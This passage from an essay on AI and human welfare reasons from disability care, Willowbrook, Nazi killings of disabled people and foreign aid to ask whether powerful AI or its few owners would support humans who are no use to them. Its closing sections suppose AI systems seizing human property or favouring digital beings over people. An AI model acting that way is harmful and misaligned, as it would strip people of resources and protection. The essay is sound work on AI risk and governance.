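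The theories of self-interested rulers that Thompson applies to superintelligence may fit better than the experience of clients, but even rulers depend on soldiers and tax collectors. How societies treat people who can neither help nor threaten them may be better evidence of how a being that depends on nobody would treat humans.

### People whom societies support without needing them

Many countries house, feed and care for people with severe intellectual disabilities who will never work, vote or organize a strike. This is probably the best counterexample to the first premise, that the powerful help only those they need or fear.

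Taxpayers support care for others partly because they expect to need the same help. Anyone can have a stroke, so a healthy taxpayer has a selfish reason to support disability pensions. But taxpayers also pay for the care of people born with severe disabilities, a position they can't end up in themselves. They might have a child or grandchild who needs that care, but this gives no selfish reason to voters who don't expect to have either.

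Legal responsibility alone has sometimes protected disabled people very poorly. In the 1960s, New York State kept about 6,000 people in filthy wards at Willowbrook, an institution on Staten Island built for 4,000. Conditions began to change after 1972, when a television reporter showed them to the public and parents sued the state. The state agreed to reforms in 1975. The residents had no leverage over the state, but their parents could sue it and television viewers could vote.

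Sympathy also protects people less when those who feel it cannot act on it. Nazi Germany murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. After relatives and clergy protested, the government stopped its central gassing program in 1941, but the killing continued by less visible means. The support that disabled people receive today is an exception to the idea that patrons help only those they need, but it is less reassuring than it first appears because it rests largely on sympathy from people who have power of their own.

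If a few people controlled AI, they would still have relatives and friends. But if each of the essay's 10,000 owners looked after 150 people, together they would protect 1.5 million, less than 0.02 percent of humanity, and everyone else would depend on the sympathy of strangers.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much strangers' sympathy is worth. Rich donor countries have recently given around 0.3 percent of their national income to people abroad who cannot vote in their elections, and some of that money buys influence. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency and canceled most of its programs, and the people who relied on them had no say. Yet if AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 0.3 percent of it would be three times everything the world produces now. Humans might live very well on such sympathy as long as land and energy remained plentiful.

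Duvenaud expects trouble when resources become scarce. He imagines a family living happily on an acre of land that could instead support millions of digital beings, whom the government finds more deserving. An AI's sympathy could then work against humans, because it would also feel sympathy for the digital beings. A landlord with too little rice also has to choose between families, but each family needs about the same amount, whereas a digital being would need far less than a human.

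The law might protect humans more reliably if AI systems needed it too. Duvenaud points to English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution. He thinks they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew much richer. He offers this as a warning to people who expect ownership to keep them in charge, but it should reassure anyone who mainly fears starving. Factory owners needed courts to protect their property, and the same courts protected the aristocrats' estates.

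AI systems that traded with one another might likewise hesitate to seize human property, because doing so could make their own less secure. But the powerful can write property law that protects them and leaves others out, as Sardinian shepherds found when their common pasture became private land. Humans would be safest if the same rules protected both them and AI systems, so that AI systems could not remove humans' protection without losing their own.
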